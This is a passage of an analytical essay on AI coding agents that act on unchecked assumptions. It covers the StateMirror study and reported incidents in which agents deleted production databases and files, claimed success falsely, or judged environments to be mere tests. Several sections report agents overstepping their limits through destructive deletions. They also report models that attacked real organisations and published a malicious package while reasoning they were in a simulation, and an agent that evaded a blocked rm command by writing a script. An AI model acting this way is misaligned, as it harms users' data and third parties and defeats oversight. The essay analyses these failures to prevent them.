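which is the teacher's behaviour averaged over every state that looks like *o* to the student. *RAIL* (2026) draws the consequence that a student must give the same action probabilities in two states it can't tell apart, so it cannot match the teacher where the difference matters.

Weihs and colleagues show how badly this can turn out with a game of four doors. The first door needs a code and has a reward of 1. The other three are unlocked, but one has a reward of 2 and the other two have a reward of -2. A teacher who knows what is behind each door always opens the one worth 2. The student, who doesn't know, learns to open one of the three unlocked doors at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. Working out the code would have earned it 1, but the teacher never touches that door, so the student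 has no example to copy. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes the same difficulty for exploration in general, because a fully informed expert never demonstrates it.

The parallel with language models is imperfect, because much of their training text was written by people who didn't know the answer either, and records of terminal sessions contain many directory listings. So a model gives some probability to looking first. The averaging account predicts that this probability will be too low to the extent that the model learned from people who already knew what they were deleting.

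### How literally to take the formula

The sum is an idealisation. It holds mathematically for any way of dividing up the possible states, provided that texts and states have a joint probability distribution, but this does not mean that a model stores a list of server states with a probability for each. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* demonstrates the sum's effect for training data drawn from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are far simpler than internet text.

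Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to describe what a model does without such a list. When asked to think of an object, the model answers each question consistently with its earlier answers without having picked an object. When the player gives up, it names one that fits all the answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. One can describe this as maintaining a set of possible objects, but Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether anything inside the model represents the set.

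If asked what `tmp_export` holds, an agent that has not looked inside could similarly answer "old log files" in one run and "a CSV export" in the next. But the directory's contents are already on the disk, whereas the game has no secret object until the model names one.

Another reason for caution, according to Wagner and Abend, is that the probability of a word is not the probability of the event it describes. They cite research in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, probably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A 90 percent probability on the token that begins a delete command is therefore not a 90 percent chance that the directory is disposable. Wagner and Abend recommend having the model state its probabilities in words or numbers as part of its answer. Stated probabilities have a clear meaning, though they aren't necessarily accurate. Stating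 them would also help an agent, because it can't give the chance that somebody uses `tmp_export` without mentioning that somebody might.

### When a guess becomes part of the record

Many agents write out some reasoning before each command, and they usually commit to an assumption there, in a sentence such as "`tmp_export` contains leftover temporary files". A delete command is then the natural continuation, and how the program samples it makes little difference.

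The sentence also stays with the disk report and the directory listing in the context, the text from which the model produces everything that follows. The scaffold normally labels which text came from a tool and which from the model, but the sentence itself would read the same whether or not the agent had opened the directory and found old logs.

A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose that people who know a directory is disposable write a sentence like this half the time, and people who know it is in use write it 1 percent of the time. A reader who began at 90 percent and trusts the writer should then move to

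$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.01} \approx 0.998$$

That would be correct if the writer had looked, but the agent hadn't, so the chance is still 90 percent. A model that continues its own text as it would an informed person's will treat its guess as evidence that the guess is true. How strongly real models do this has to be measured, not calculated, and training on their own runs may teach them to discount what they wrote without checking.

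Asking the model several times does not help much. If it chooses deletion 90 percent of the time, a majority vote among five independent samples chooses deletion about 99 percent of the time, even though none of the five has opened the directory. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) similarly criticizes many existing methods for making agents' reasoning more reliable. These methods sample several lines of reasoning or add an outside critic, but do not explicitly verify whether the agent had evidence for each step when it took it, so beliefs that share the same unsupported basis can pass repeatedly. A record that marked each entry as observed or guessed would at least keep the two apart.

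### False assumptions in 4,398 recorded runs

How often do agents issue commands whose presuppositions are false? Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, counted such cases in the recorded runs of a coding agent. For an action *a* proposed in state *s*, let φ(*a*) be the set of statements that the action implicitly assumes, and let ψ(*p*, *s*) be a check that returns whether statement *p* is true in *s*. The violated assumptions are

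$$H(a, s) = \{\, p \mid p \in \phi(a),\ \psi(p, s) = \text{false} \,\}$$

Shan and colleagues call the action a hallucinated tool call if the set *H* contains anything. One of their examples is the command `python reproduce.py`, run in a directory `/repo` that doesn't contain that file. The action assumes that `/repo` exists, which is true, and that `/repo/reproduce.py` exists, which is false, so *H* contains the second statement.

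The runs come from a public collection in which SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, tried to fix reported bugs in Python projects. Shan and colleagues kept at most one failed and one successful run per bug, leaving 3,560 failed and 838 successful runs, with 120,801 actions in total. They automatically selected candidates from failed commands and from editor commands the scaffold had rejected. Two of the researchers independently checked each candidate against the state of the files at that moment, and a third settled disagreements.

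They confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls, about 8 percent of all actions. At least one occurred in 46.6 percent of failed runs and 32.3 percent of successful ones. This gap does not by itself show that false assumptions cause failure, because failed runs were also longer, averaging about 30 actions compared with 16, which gave the agent more chances to make a mistake. The rates per action are closer, at 8.2 percent in failed runs and 6.2 percent in successful ones.

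| Type of false assumption | Share of the 9,595 calls | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| File system and current directory | 43.3% | Opening a file at a path that doesn't exist |
| Python modules and names | 41.9% | Importing a name that the package doesn't export |
| Tool formats and editor state | 14.7% | Passing a line number where the tool expects a file name |
| Command, test and runtime state | 0.04% | Relying on the wrong version of a dependency |

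Most of these mistakes come from default reasoning. In one case, the agent wrote an import for `textual.src`, a plausible layout, but the project kept its code in `src/textual`.

Shan and colleagues also measured how much work recovery took. They followed 1,606 episodes in which they could identify what the agent was trying to reach, such as a module or a file. They excluded rejected editor commands because agents rarely run those again. In 1,120 episodes, the agent eventually ran the intended command successfully, which took a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 30.3 percent, it never retried, continued for a median of 18 more steps and failed the task.

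The collection dates from 2024, so the rates describe older models. The effects of the errors also depend on whether the agent received a sign that something was wrong. In all of these cases it did, because a command failed or the editor rejected it.

### StateMirror: checking the assumptions before the command runs

Shan and colleagues then built a checker, also called StateMirror, that the scaffold consults before it runs a command. It works without a language model, in these steps:

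1. It puts the proposed action into a standard form. If the action runs a Python script, the checker reads the script too.
2. It extracts the assumptions it can recognise. Reading a file assumes that the file exists, creating one usually assumes that the parent directory exists, and an import assumes that the module exists and exports the requested name. If it can't work out a value (a path that the script will only compute while running, for instance), it leaves that assumption out.
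3. It tests each assumption with a read-only probe of the files, the installed packages or the tool definitions.
4. It reports the assumptions that came out false, and in its blocking mode it stops the action if one of them was necessary, so that the model can propose another.

The researchers tested the checker on 2,508 actions from the failed runs of four coding agents, of which 1,401 were hallucinated tool calls. It caught 72.2 percent of these (its recall), and 94.0 percent of its warnings were right (its precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.817, compared with 0.604 for the best of three language models that judged the same actions. This comparison somewhat overstates the checker's advantage, because 56 percent of the test actions were hallucinated, and a program that flagged every action would have scored about 0.72. The precision is more informative, and it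 remained high in live use, where the checker gave 50 warnings over 3,829 actions and immediate failures confirmed 46 of them. The checker took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per action, whereas the language models took 14 seconds or more.

The system missed 390 hallucinated calls, nearly three quarters of them because it failed to extract the relevant code, command or file contents. Few of the misses came from probing an assumption and getting a wrong answer. The system can probe only the assumptions that its extractor was built to recognise.

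Given only a warning as feedback, agents repaired 95 of 100 faulty actions. In a further trial, Shan and colleagues took 79 tasks on which the checker had found a faulty action and continued each run from that point with blocking switched on. Average time fell by 15.8 percent and token use by 11.8 percent, but the agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks, the same number as without blocking. The agent would have received an error message anyway, so the checker mostly reduced the time and tokens it needed to recover.

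When a probe can't establish whether an assumption holds, StateMirror records the uncertainty but lets the action pass, as it would if the assumption were true. This is sensible for a missing module, because a wrong pass wastes only a few steps, whereas blocking every doubtful action would make the agent unusable. But if the assumption is "nobody else uses `tmp_export`", the same policy would allow the deletions that most need another check.

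In any case, StateMirror has no such predicate to test. For `rm -rf tmp_export`, its published vocabulary covers only the assumptions that the path exists and that the `rm` program is available. Both are true, so it would give no warning. The definition of *H* is broad enough to cover the billing job that reads the directory, because φ(*a*) includes everything the action implicitly assumes. The hard part is writing an extractor that finds such assumptions and a probe that can determine whether they hold.

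### Errors that leave no message

All 9,595 calls began as failed or rejected commands, so the count excludes false assumptions that let the command succeed. Shan and colleagues explicitly set aside actions that run successfully but fail the task. The table above therefore shows how the errors that produced a message divide up, but it isn't evidence that assumptions about other users or the value of data are rarely false.

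The selection matters because the two kinds of mistake differ systematically. If an agent wrongly assumes that something exists, its next command usually fails because the thing is missing. If the agent wrongly assumes that nothing is there, its next command usually doesn't depend on finding anything, so it succeeds in deleting the directory or overwriting the file. During a run, then, the agent gets plenty of correction for the first mistake and almost none for the second.

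This tendency has exceptions in both directions, because whether a false assumption produces an error depends on the command's design. `rm -f` gives no error when the path is missing, while `rmdir` fails if the directory is not empty. StateMirror's conditions for editor commands include one predicate that requires a path to be absent.

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how much this design matters for edits to program files. An action can succeed, fail cleanly (it has no effect and the agent is told so), or fail silently (it has the wrong effect and the agent is not told). An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 presupposes that those lines have not moved since the agent read the file. In a test with 640 edits to 224 Python files, shifting the contents by one line caused edits by line number to silently corrupt 99.1 percent of the files. Search-and-replace edits, which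 quote the text to be changed, never silently corrupted a file under exact matching, because they failed cleanly if the quoted text had changed.

A search-and-replace edit includes the text that the agent expects to find, so the program can check that the text is there. An agent can build a similar check into a deletion by listing `tmp_export`, deleting by name only the files it has seen and judged disposable, and finishing with `rmdir`. If the directory contains a file that the agent didn't know about, the last step fails and the file survives. However, the agent could still delete a file it has seen without knowing that another program or user reads it.

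Exact matching produced no silent failures partly because the program refused to act when several places matched. When Althoubi had it take the first match instead, silent failures rose from zero to 2 percent. Althoubi also built a checker that caught 95.8 percent of 7,944 invalid shell commands, but "invalid" meant a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax or an unsupported option. `rm -rf tmp_export` has none of these faults, and the checker by design does not judge whether the intended change is a good idea.

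Read-only commands can also mislead an agent silently. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studies online services that return wrong answers in a valid format with a success status code. An agent that asks a monitoring service how many programs read `tmp_export` might receive an incorrect zero that it can't distinguish from a correct one. A second query sometimes exposes the error, because the number of programs that read the directory and the number that don't should add up to the total.

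In those experiments, agents that received such a warning still tended to give a number, and 70.1 percent of their answers were wrong. Adding a short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2 percent, although the effect varied greatly between models. The same instruction had no effect without the warning.

A user also can't rely on the agent's closing report to reveal the problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) documents agents that report success when the records contradict them, such as an airline agent that confirmed a $686 refund that wasn't in the database. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, such false claims made up 75.8 percent of the failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. Language models that reviewed the runs often missed the false claims because they treated confident wording or a long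 sequence of actions as evidence of success.

The rate of false claims was 3 percent in settings where an independent process could verify what the agent had done, compared with 44 to 52 percent elsewhere in the same benchmark. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* cautions that more such settings are needed to establish the cause. On the server, the deletion of `tmp_export` may not be independently checked until the billing job tries to read it that night.

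## Treating what is not recorded as not existing

The deletion of `tmp_export` is an invented example, but developers have reported real losses in which an agent acted on an incomplete record or check. These reports show how the mistake happens but not how often, because developers rarely post about cases where a missing entry correctly indicated that nothing was there.

### Terraform's state file as a closed-world record

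Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community offering free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. About an hour after he started, the agent deleted the servers behind the courses and their database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* is Grigorev's detailed account of what went wrong.

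He managed his cloud resources (servers, databases, networks) with a program called Terraform. The user describes the resources that should exist in configuration files, and Terraform records the ones it has created in a separate state file. Let *C* be the resources in the configuration and *S* the resources in the state file. The command `terraform plan` shows what Terraform would change, `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` removes what Terraform manages. In the simplest case,

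$$\text{created by apply} = C \setminus S, \qquad \text{removed by destroy} = S$$

Neither expression refers to what is running in the cloud account. Terraform does check whether each resource in the state file still exists in AWS, but it doesn't search for resources that the file omits. The state file is therefore a closed-world record, like Reiter's airline database.

With this design, `terraform destroy` leaves alone a server that somebody created by hand and never recorded, which is a clear benefit. The design works as long as everyone who manages the same resources uses the same up-to-date state file. Terraform can't check this when the file is stored locally, because a project whose state file is on another computer looks just like a new project.

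Grigorev had recently changed laptops. He thought the state file was in Amazon's online storage, but it was still on his old computer. On the new laptop, *S* was empty, so Terraform planned to create everything in the configuration, including the course platform that was already running. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled expecting five or six new resources and seeing a plan for a hundred. He had turned off the agent's permission checks, so it was already applying the plan as he took in the number. He stopped it and asked why it was creating so much. The agent correctly explained that Terraform was treating every resource as not yet created, but by then some duplicates were running.

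A read-only command listing the databases in the AWS account would have shown the live one. Running `terraform state list` would have returned nothing, even though the platform had years of data. The agent had reason to be suspicious without running either command. It had earlier advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate from the existing project, so its context already referred to infrastructure that the plan treated as missing.

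Still, a person running the same command on that laptop would have got the same plan. The false conclusion that nothing existed came from Terraform's rule and Grigorev's belief about where the file was, so the duplicates are weak evidence about how language models reason.

### The restored file

Grigorev had lost nothing at this point. He told the agent to identify the duplicates with the AWS command-line tool and delete only those. According to the interview, he also told it not to touch production (the live system) and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the old resources with the new ones. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the older one.

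The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, reasoning that it would be cleaner to remove the duplicates through Terraform because Terraform had created them. The table shows how what that command would do changed during the evening.

| State file in the working folder | What it listed | What `terraform destroy` would remove |
|---|---|---|
| None, on the new laptop | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the interrupted `apply` | The duplicates created so far | Those duplicates |
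| After the agent unpacked the archive | The live course platform | The live course platform |

The agent's argument was sound for the state file it had just replaced. The older file now in place predated the duplicates and didn't list them, so the command couldn't remove them. Grigorev and the agent both acted as if the state file contained only duplicates. Nothing they had seen mentioned production, and neither had checked the file's contents. `terraform state list` would have listed the live database, and `terraform plan -destroy` would have shown everything about to be destroyed.

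Fortune (2026) traced the incident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the deletion, because the laptop's original state file listed nothing in production. Terraform could not delete the course platform until the missing record was restored.

The command removed the database, the private network, the server cluster, the load balancers and the machine used for secure access. Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. But when he opened the AWS console, it showed no backups, because deleting the database had deleted them too.

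Grigorev handled this missing fact better than the earlier ones, writing that he wasn't sure whether the backup was gone or just not visible to him. He paid for higher-level support, which added about 10 percent to his AWS bill, and the support staff found a snapshot that the console didn't show. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, and one table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. If he had treated the console's list as complete, he would have given up on data that still existed.

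### 48,218 files behind 614 junctions

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* noted on 25 September that the post had disappeared. The details therefore come from press reports, and nobody outside can check them against the agent's logs.

TechRadar's *I broke something* describes how a developer gave an agent 11 repairs to make to software for analysing historical stock-options data. The developer told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test copy called the mirror, which meant deleting the old one first.

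The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to other folders on the same computer. These junctions led to the live project. The deletion followed them and removed 55,550 files, though only the 7,332 in the mirror were meant to be deleted.

According to a Czech report, Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent had written its own Python script for the deletion, and the script was supposed to avoid following symbolic links. A symbolic link also points to another file or folder, but Windows treats it as a different kind of object from a junction. The protection therefore didn't cover junctions, and the script followed one into the live files.

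So the agent had included a safeguard against folders that lead somewhere else, but it treated "not a symbolic link" as "not a link of any kind". In the softbot's terms, a test for symbolic links gives complete information only about symbolic links. Experienced programmers make this mistake too. For example, Python's own function for deleting a folder and its contents followed junctions on Windows until version 3.8.

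The Windows command `dir /AL /S`, run on the mirror, would have listed the junctions, but it helps only someone who knows to look for them. A dry run would have been a more general check. The script could have collected the files without deleting any, worked out where each one was actually stored, and reported those outside the mirror. It would have found 48,218 such files, whatever kind of link led to them.

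The loss extended to the project's history. Git, the developer's version-control program, stores earlier versions of files in a hidden folder, and the script deleted most of the important data there. Git's index survived and still listed 7,221 file paths, but the stored contents were gone. An agent that checked only the index afterwards could have made the opposite mistake and concluded that the files were safe because their names were listed.

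Each unwanted deletion succeeded, so the script ran with no sign of a problem, as with the errors without messages described earlier. The agent noticed afterwards and told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

### Gemini CLI and the folder that may never have existed

A case from July 2025 is often cited as an example of an agent wrongly treating a command as successful. Slashdot identifies the user as Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware who described himself as a curious product manager, not a developer. He asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to rename the folder it was working in and move the files there into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI-related harm, the agent replied that it couldn't rename its own working folder and suggested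 creating a new folder and moving the files there. Gupta later couldn't find the new folder on his desktop.

In the usual explanation, the `mkdir` command that should have created the folder failed, and the agent continued as if it had succeeded. Windows then treated each move as a renaming and gave every file the same name, so each file overwrote the previous one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* gives the same explanation, qualified with "reportedly" and "allegedly". If this explanation is right, the agent took the absence of a visible error as proof that there was no error.

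The evidence for this is thin. The agent itself told Gupta only that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently". Gupta's own analysis developed the explanation further, but he acknowledged that he had almost no knowledge of how the Windows command line works and had written the analysis with the help of AI. A Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage quotes that admission, and several commenters there disputed the mechanism:

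- One pointed out that repeated overwriting should have left a single file with the new folder's name on the desktop, but the directory listing showed none.
- Another wrote that Windows refuses to move several files onto one file name and prints an error.
- A third claimed that Windows would have created the missing folder, which contradicts the second.

Others suspected that the tool's restriction to the project folder had interfered with `mkdir` or the moves. Gupta's report is good evidence that he lost files, but it doesn't establish how. One account in the AI Incident Database omits this uncertainty and states that the agent never created the folder, although the agent had offered this only as a likely cause.

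The agent's closing message is a clearer example of closed-world reasoning. The agent told Gupta that it couldn't search outside the project folder, that the folder was now empty, and that it had lost his data. The first two statements don't imply the third, because the files might have been elsewhere on the disk, where the agent couldn't look. Gupta's own search suggests that the files were gone, but the agent couldn't have known that from what it had observed.

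The agent could have tried listing the desktop after `mkdir` and before the first move. A missing folder or a blocked listing would have been reason enough not to move files there. The agent could also have copied the files, checked the copies and only then deleted the originals. The damage was limited because Gupta had set up a separate folder for his experiments.

### User instructions, missing protections and untested backups

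Many readers of these reports blamed the users, and Grigorev largely agrees. He wrote that the incident was his fault, that he had relied too heavily on the agent to run Terraform, and that he hadn't fully tested his backups. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* presents his case as one of improper supervision. In the Hacker News thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), the commenter grizmaldi argued that it made no difference whether a person or a bot ran Terraform. Terraform has separate `plan` and `apply` commands so that somebody can read the plan before it is applied.

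That criticism is fair. Grigorev had also combined the two projects against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Keeping them separate would have excluded the live platform from the cleanup.

Some critics say that the agent only did what Grigorev told it to do. He did agree to `terraform destroy`, but a user's approval is a weak safeguard when the user and the agent share the same false assumption. (In his post he says that he didn't stop the agent, while in the interview he remembers liking the idea.) He had asked for the removal of duplicates, and he agreed because he thought the command would remove only those. The agent had made that belief false when it unpacked the archive, which swapped in his production state file. Grigorev says that if he had been working by hand, he wouldn't have unpacked that file there and then run `destroy`, because he knows exactly what that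 does. But he hadn't noticed the swap, and the agent didn't warn him about it.

The developer in the September incident explicitly told the agent to leave the original files alone, so their instructions are harder to fault. Critics on Reddit focused on the lack of a remote backup. This made the files harder to recover, but the script would have followed the junctions even with a backup.

Protections can prevent the damage even when the agent and the user are both mistaken. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection for the database in both Terraform and AWS, so an ordinary `destroy` command should now fail when it reaches the database. He has also stopped letting agents execute Terraform commands. In the interview, he argues for limiting what an agent can reach instead of blocking particular commands. He recalls a post about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which was blocked from using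 `rm -rf` and wrote a Python script to delete the files instead. A Python script also deleted the files in the September case, so a filter that looked only for delete commands would probably have missed it. Restricting the agent to the mirror folder might also have failed if the restriction compared only path names, because every path through a junction begins inside the mirror. Running the script under an account that couldn't modify the live files would have protected them.

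Assumptions about backups can also be false. Grigorev knew that AWS made a snapshot every night and inferred that he would have one if the database disappeared. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) similarly distinguishes a Git repository from an independent backup, since one destructive operation can destroy both the files and a history stored beside them. Grigorev now keeps additional copies that Terraform doesn't manage. He also set up a nightly job that creates a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it to check that the backup can be restored.

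## Treating a live system as a test system

An agent may know that a database exists but mistake a live database for a test one. In the DataTalks.Club incident, Terraform's record left out the live platform. In the cases below, by contrast, the agent had the live system's address or identifier but acted as though nobody depended on the system. This is usually a mistake of default reasoning, in which the agent assumes the typical case.

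It is hard for an agent to tell whether a system is live. Developers normally keep a production version for customers and a staging or test version for trying out changes. They make the two as similar as they can, so that a change that works in staging will also work in production. Both may have the same tables and software, and similar addresses. The difference is that people depend on the production version, and the database may not record that.

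The agent therefore has to infer whether the system is live or a test. "Test" is often a good guess because coding agents do much of their work on copies, and training in disposable environments may strengthen the expectation. But a guess that is usually right can still be a bad basis for deleting things. Suppose that 95 of 100 databases are test databases, and that losing a live one is as bad as having to run 1,000 checks. An agent that assumes all 100 are test databases and wipes them loses five live ones, which is as bad as running 5,000 checks, while checking every database first would take only 100.

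### PocketOS: a deletion meant for staging

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations and customers. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, it found that some credentials didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It used an access token that turned out to cover far more than staging. The volume held the production database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

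The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only". The guess had some basis, because Railway offers separate environments so that an action in one doesn't affect another, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog. An agent that starts work in staging could expect the things it finds there to belong to staging. But the request it sent contained only the volume's identifier, which didn't limit the deletion to one environment. The agent could have tested its guess without changing anything by looking up which environments used that volume.

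The agent also had not observed whether the deletion could be undone. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately. The support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) concerns another customer's deletion eleven days earlier. In it, a Railway employee quotes documentation stating that the command permanently deletes a volume and its data. An agent that read the quoted sentence would have learned that the deletion was irreversible, but not which environment the volume belonged to.

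Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

The main evidence that the agent assumed the deletion would stay within staging is its answer when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised caution because some of the details came from the chatbot.

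A log of the session could confirm the agent's statements that it hadn't read Railway's documentation and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Its statement about what it had guessed is harder to check, because an agent can act on an assumption without writing it down.

When the agent answered, its context included the outcome, Crane's question and the rules it was supposed to follow. Its answer began with a rule against guessing and then described its conduct as guessing. An agent can produce an explanation that fits everything so far without having settled on it earlier, just as a model playing twenty questions can name an object that fits its previous answers without having chosen it at the start.

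The agent's admission that it guessed without verifying does little to show what caused the request. If the agent had instead copied the wrong identifier, or had never considered which environment the volume belonged to, it would have sent the same request and the admission would have fitted just as well. Abdelwahab also thinks agents often misunderstand the difference between production and staging, but he presents this as a general observation and cites no record of this agent's reasoning.

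Anything the agent wrote before it sent the request would be better evidence. It would also help to rerun the agent many times from just before the request, with the volume clearly labelled as production. If it usually stopped, the belief about staging probably mattered, but if it still deleted the volume, the cause was something else.

### A live database in the place of a scratch copy

The second case is from 28 July 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer with the username Alone_Ad_3375 wrote on Reddit that they had tried Claude Code and that it wiped their whole database within ten minutes. They had built the project with less capable models, which had never done this.

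Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, gives a fuller account. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure without supervision. The agent used Prisma, a tool that keeps a history of changes to a database's tables, known as migrations. It ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database's address as the `--shadow-database-url` option.

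*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma replays the whole migration history in a scratch copy, called a shadow database, to work out what the real database should look like. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. It usually creates and deletes this copy itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to provide an address for it.

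With the live address in that position, Prisma erased all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from outdated migrations. Two tables were missing from those migrations, so they disappeared completely. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with its users and reviews. The damage was limited because the site had almost no users and the developer could regenerate most of the content. According to Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика уже через 10 минут использования*, the developer restored 96 pages and lacked backups for only 21.

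Antipov states in the headline that Opus 5 confused the working environment with a test one. The reported facts show that the agent treated the live database as disposable, but they don't establish that it believed this. It may have known that the database was live and assumed that a command called `diff` would only compare things, in which case its false default was about the command, not the database. It may also have passed the right address to the wrong option. People make this mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, on Railway's support site, azarapersi reports losing a production database by passing its address to the same option, and doesn't mention an agent.

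Before running the command, the agent could have compared the address with the one the website used, or counted the rows in the database. A scratch database would be unlikely to contain users and reviews. Counting the rows only afterward could have seemed to confirm the agent's assumption, because the command would have left the live database with mostly empty tables, much like a newly created test database.

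Madden blames such losses on the tool rather than the agent, and promotes the latest version of Prisma as the remedy. That version no longer uses a shadow database, so that mistake is impossible. Each database also carries a marker showing its schema version, and a migration won't run if the marker doesn't match the version the migration starts from. This catches many wrong addresses. But a production database and a test database with the same schema both pass the check, because the marker doesn't record whether anyone needs the data.

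### Simulated targets that turned out to be real

In the third case, the evaluators told the agent that the live system was a test system, which no user had done in the first two. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which the company's models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

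All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines to find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the environment, had left the connection open.

The models could therefore reason validly to a false conclusion. If there is no internet access and the agent can reach a server, then the server isn't on the internet. Realistic details did little to undermine this conclusion because, as Anthropic points out, such exercises often include them on purpose. The three models responded differently when stronger evidence appeared.

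Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the four runs against one organisation, which shared its name with the fictional target. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The attack had seemed permissible because the model believed the target was simulated. Once it dropped that belief, it needed other evidence that the company had agreed to take part, and it had none.

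Claude Mythos 5 considered publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Early in the run it wrote that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then argued that it was still in a simulation because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites) behind its connections, and because the systems gave the year as 2026.

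Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with the second reason. For any piece of evidence *e*,

$$\frac{P(\text{simulated} \mid e)}{P(\text{real} \mid e)} = \frac{P(\text{simulated})}{P(\text{real})} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{simulated})}{P(e \mid \text{real})}$$

The run took place in 2026, so a correctly set clock on a real system was certain to show that year. The last fraction therefore can't be greater than one, and the date can't be evidence that the system was simulated. The model presumably treated the date as suspicious because most of its training text was older. Similarly, unfamiliar certificate authorities are weak evidence, because an agent with outdated knowledge will also meet them on the real internet.

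Meanwhile, the model passed over evidence that it was not in a simulation. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and it first needed a phone number to get one. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found an email provider that worked. It is hard to see why anyone would build these obstacles into an exercise. Suppose the model began 99 percent sure that it was in a simulation, and the obstacles were 20 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. The odds of a simulation would fall from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, leaving roughly a 17 percent chance that the registry was real. By the model's own standard, that was far too high to publish the package. The model published it anyway, and the package ran on 15 real systems. When automated scanners began installing it, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

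The third model, an internal research model, also assumed for most of its run that the machines it reached were simulated. Then it noticed that a machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. The account was good evidence, because the designers of an exercise have reason to make its target realistic but little reason to build an unrelated company's account around it. Even so, Anthropic would have wanted the model to stop sooner.

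The research model was the newest of the three and Opus 4.7 was the oldest, so the results are consistent with improvement over time. Anthropic cautions against concluding much from this, since each model faced a different scenario and different evidence. The comparison is also limited because a run counted as an incident only if the model broke into a real system, which would exclude any run in which a model noticed the open connection and stopped at once.

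Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents has changed. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model's goals or conduct. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still attributed them to operational failures but added two alignment problems, recklessness and motivated reasoning. Motivated reasoning here means that the models may have interpreted contrary evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. This finding is preliminary, and Anthropic is investigating it by rerunning the models with targeted changes to the environment and examining their internal states. One useful change would be to present the same evidence where concluding that the environment is simulated would not help the model finish its task. If the model still reached that conclusion, the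 cause would look more like a mistaken default than motivated reasoning.

### Suspicion of being tested

Mythos 5 had been told that it was in a simulation, but the further reasons it found for believing this would be available in almost any environment. For example, an agent working on a customer's server also sees a date later than most of its training text. If that date were evidence of a test, it would be evidence of one in nearly every real deployment. Suspicion of being tested can therefore work as a default, where the agent assumes its environment is simulated when it can't directly observe whether it is.

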